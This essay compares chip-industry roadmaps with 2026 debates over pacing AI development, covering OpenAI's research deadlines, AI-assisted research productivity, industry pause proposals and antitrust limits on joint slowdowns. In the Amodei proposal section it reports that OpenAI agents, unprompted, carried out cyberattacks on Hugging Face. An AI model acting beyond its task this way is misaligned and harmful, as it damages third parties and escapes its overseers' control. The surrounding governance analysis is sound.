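Nvidia can coordinate so many other companies because it buys so much. The Next Platform estimates that systems with Nvidia processors made up between 61% and 77% of the world's server sales in 2025. It suggests that Nvidia may be the only company able to bring optical connections between chips into mass production, which would lower their price for everybody. IBM and Intel once led the move to new wafer sizes in the same way, until the cost became too high for a single company.

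Nvidia has also changed its development work to fit the schedule. According to Tom's Hardware, it cut the development cycle for its central processors from four years to two. The Vera processor came out with Rubin in 2026, and the next, Rosa, is due with Feynman in 2028. If AI tools make chip design cheaper, Nvidia would probably find it easiest to keep the yearly dates and put more, or more varied, products into each release. An extra release between the yearly ones would be hard to sell to customers whose buildings weren't ready for it.

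Nvidia has kept to the dates on its roadmap better than to the products. Rubin systems began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, as planned. But Nvidia dropped another Rubin processor, the CPX, from the roadmap months after unveiling it. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, describes a rumour that the new 144-package racks had slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the rumour. If Rubin Ultra shipped on time in racks of the old size, Nvidia would keep its yearly schedule but double a rack's performance instead of quadrupling it. This would be similar to Intel introducing nodes on schedule that brought smaller savings.

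### OpenAI's deadlines

OpenAI has set precise dates for goals that are much harder to measure. In October 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company expected to have AI systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. The Information remarked on how specific this was. Chief executive Sam Altman gave the same deadlines, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

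The goals have influenced what OpenAI works on. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that the company made the automated researcher its "North Star" and combined its work on reasoning, agents and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to achieve it. In this respect, the dates resemble SEMATECH's two-year goal, which gave a research organisation something to plan its programmes around.

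OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Heaven had described the goal in similar terms in March, so OpenAI did not write the definition afterwards to fit the result. But it did take the measurements itself. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The definition allows this, though someone with a stricter definition might say that OpenAI missed the date. It is easier to agree on whether a chipmaker has met a target such as lines 130 nanometres wide.

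A more important difference is that a chipmaker ready for a new node before its toolmakers has to wait for them, while OpenAI could start using an automated researcher as soon as it worked, on computers it already had. It has no reason to hold back until March 2028 for the sake of coordination, so better research tools should bring the date forward. Nobody else's equipment becomes useless if OpenAI beats or misses that deadline.

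Computing capacity is the exception. OpenAI plans its capacity as far ahead as 2030, and sites, power and chips have to be ready together, as they do for any large Nvidia customer. OpenAI commits money to these plans long before it can know whether it will meet its research goals. If it misses a research date, the investment is still fairly safe, because the company can use the same computers for other research or to serve customers. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. In that case, the construction schedule could limit the research schedule.

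### Are the trends in AI also targets?

Several regular trends in AI resemble the early curve of Moore's law. Scaling laws describe how a model's prediction errors fall as developers train it with more data and computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks the growth of the computing power used for training. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long the software tasks they can complete would take a person. This task length doubles roughly every four months, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). At that rate it grows eightfold a year, whereas transistor counts grew by 41% a year.

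A scaling law can help a company decide how large a training run to pay for, much as the roadmap's cost tables helped chipmakers judge a new factory. But it includes no dates, so suppliers can't use it to plan when to be ready. Epoch's trend includes dates, but it shows what companies chose to spend, so it would act as a target only if companies spent more when they fell behind it.

By the same test, METR's measurements would be a target if developers hurried when their models fell below the curve, or delayed releases when their models were ahead of it. OpenAI and Anthropic have given other reasons for their goals and delays, such as wanting an automated researcher or needing better safeguards. A company could still watch the curve privately and adjust its budget, as Yudkowsky supposed Intel had done with Moore's law. As with Intel, internal planning records would be the best evidence.

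Anthropic's recent growth shows how far a large AI developer's plans can be from what happens. Amodei, its chief executive, said that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year but that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic. Over three months, the two rates are

planned: 10^(1/4) ≈ 1.8 times

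actual: 80^(1/4) ≈ 3.0 times

By the end of the quarter, demand was therefore about 1.7 times what Anthropic had planned for. Chipmakers also misjudged demand, as in the 2001 recession, but they shared an expectation of when the next node would arrive. Anthropic was working from its own forecast, which customers had no reason to follow.

METR's measurements could still become a target, as Moore's observation did. If governments limited the rate of AI progress, they would need a way to measure it, and companies would then plan their work around the permitted maximum.

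### Has AI labour saved money or time?

AI developers are a better early test of the "cheaper, not faster" forecast than chipmakers, because they already use AI heavily in their own research. So far they seem to be using it to do more work while spending more.

By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of AI agents, was using more than $600 worth of AI computing a day. For the top tenth, the figure was more than $7,000. At $600 a day, 250 working days come to $150,000 a year. OpenAI calculated the daily figures at the prices outside customers pay, so its real costs are lower, but they still add a lot to the cost of employing a researcher.

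OpenAI's agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. As eWeek points out, this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers are also running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company notes that its computing power grew considerably over that period, so agents don't account for all of the increase.

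Anthropic reports a similar change. According to company figures in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, up from low single digits before early 2025. The figures also show that engineers produce about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that delegating work to AI is speeding up its research.

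The effect on overall progress appears to be much smaller than eightfold. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. In November 2026 METR found that progress was nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A simple calculation shows how an eightfold gain in coding can be consistent with these findings. If writing code takes up half of a project and becomes eight times as fast, while everything else stays the same, the project speeds up by a factor of

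1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8) ≈ 1.8

Even if the coding took no time, the project would be only twice as fast. The real gain may be lower, because eight times as much code may not be eight times as useful. OpenAI similarly says that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

A company that makes its researchers nearly twice as productive could in principle keep its old pace with about half as many of them. Neither company has described such a plan. Competition is probably the reason, since saving money helps a developer little if it falls behind its rivals. Similarly, in the model of chip development, a company spent more on each node when better tools also made delay more expensive.

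Customers now pay less for a given level of AI performance, even though the most advanced models have become more expensive to develop. Similarly, transistors became cheaper while the factories that made them became more expensive. But falling prices don't show how much AI labour saves, because better chips and algorithms invented by people also lower prices. OpenAI expects automated research to reduce the cost of advanced AI. It may be right, but its spending figures don't yet show a saving.

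### Negotiating the pace in public

In 2026, AI companies began to discuss openly whether they should slow down. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not call for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

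Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the signatories turned to the government. Many people in the industry thought a slowdown might be necessary, but no company could risk slowing down alone. Rival chipmakers had the same problem when their suppliers and others called for a slower cycle.

In September Amodei proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make their models safer.

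Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so others could check whether the companies kept their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others.

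Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support as well. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to the Indian news site ETV Bharat.

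President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes China's *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Yet the US government had already changed some release dates. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks that summer to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of another model after officials found it had similar capabilities. No authority ever had this kind of control over the dates in a chip roadmap. So far the government has used it on particular models but has not set a general pace.

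### What the first pauses changed

OpenAI's response to the July attack shows that a company can halt work on one model without doing much less research. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it imposed further restrictions on its most advanced model, Astra, because the model might be able to carry out cyberattacks.

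During the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in these training workloads fell by 59.2%, while the computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the increase offset about 85% of the reduction. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%.

reduction for Astra: 0.592 units

increase for other models: 0.85 × 0.592 ≈ 0.50 units

original use by other models: 0.50 ÷ 0.172 ≈ 2.9 units

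change in the total: −0.09 out of 3.9 units, or about −2%

Researchers had moved most of the computing power to other projects. OpenAI draws the same conclusion and suggests that discussions about pace should cover what companies do with computers they are no longer allowed to use for restricted work. The pause did not change its published goals. In September it announced that the research intern was ready on time, and it kept its March 2028 date for the automated researcher. Later that month the company announced a broader pause, covering training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Associated Press reported.

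In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage of building a language model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards first. No incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving the model's capabilities to safety and related work. Smaller research projects continued, which Amodei said would make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it.

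This is the clearest case of an AI company choosing a later date when it could have kept the earlier one. In the chip industry, by contrast, most people known to have asked for a slower cycle did not run chipmakers. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with their own proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

Anthropic's second step was to set a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times contrasts this with advice to wait 60 to 90 days.

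The 14-day waiting period will slow research by less than two weeks, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, work that would have taken 12.7 days takes 14, a loss of just over a day. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the loss is a week. The delay therefore grows with the danger Amodei wants to avoid, but it remains short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that there are six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability, in which case the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Amodei calls the measure an experiment and a small first step, and says the waiting period could grow.

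### Why a joint slowdown is legally harder than a roadmap

The chip roadmap committees agreed on when a technology should be ready, but any company could move faster. A pact to slow AI would have to prevent companies from doing so, and antitrust law treats that kind of restriction much more severely. The 1984 act that helped the chip consortia dealt with joint research. Felstead explains that US courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause could count as such an agreement, since the companies would be promising not to develop or release products.

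The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody finds a way to make them safe. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk because they have no agreement, but they also have little reason to trust that the others will stop. A formal agreement would be more reliable but legally much riskier. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would be easier to defend in court than a formal agreement.

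The commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also good evidence of an illegal agreement. Companies might argue that safety justifies the restriction, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. Even so, a company's lawyers would have to consider years of litigation and possible triple damages.

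Critics also doubt that the companies are motivated only by safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new companies more than established ones such as Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is currently winning. The chip roadmaps raised a milder version of this problem, since Intel's chairman led the committee behind the first roadmap and Intel benefited from the common schedule.

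The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, which could make some safety agreements less risky. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution, though he saw no sign in June that one was imminent. If the law required companies to stop at a certain level of capability, they would not need an agreement with each other.

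*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law that would require risk assessment, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors, and include measures to control the general pace. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports Amodei's view that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

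A US law would still leave out Chinese developers. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.
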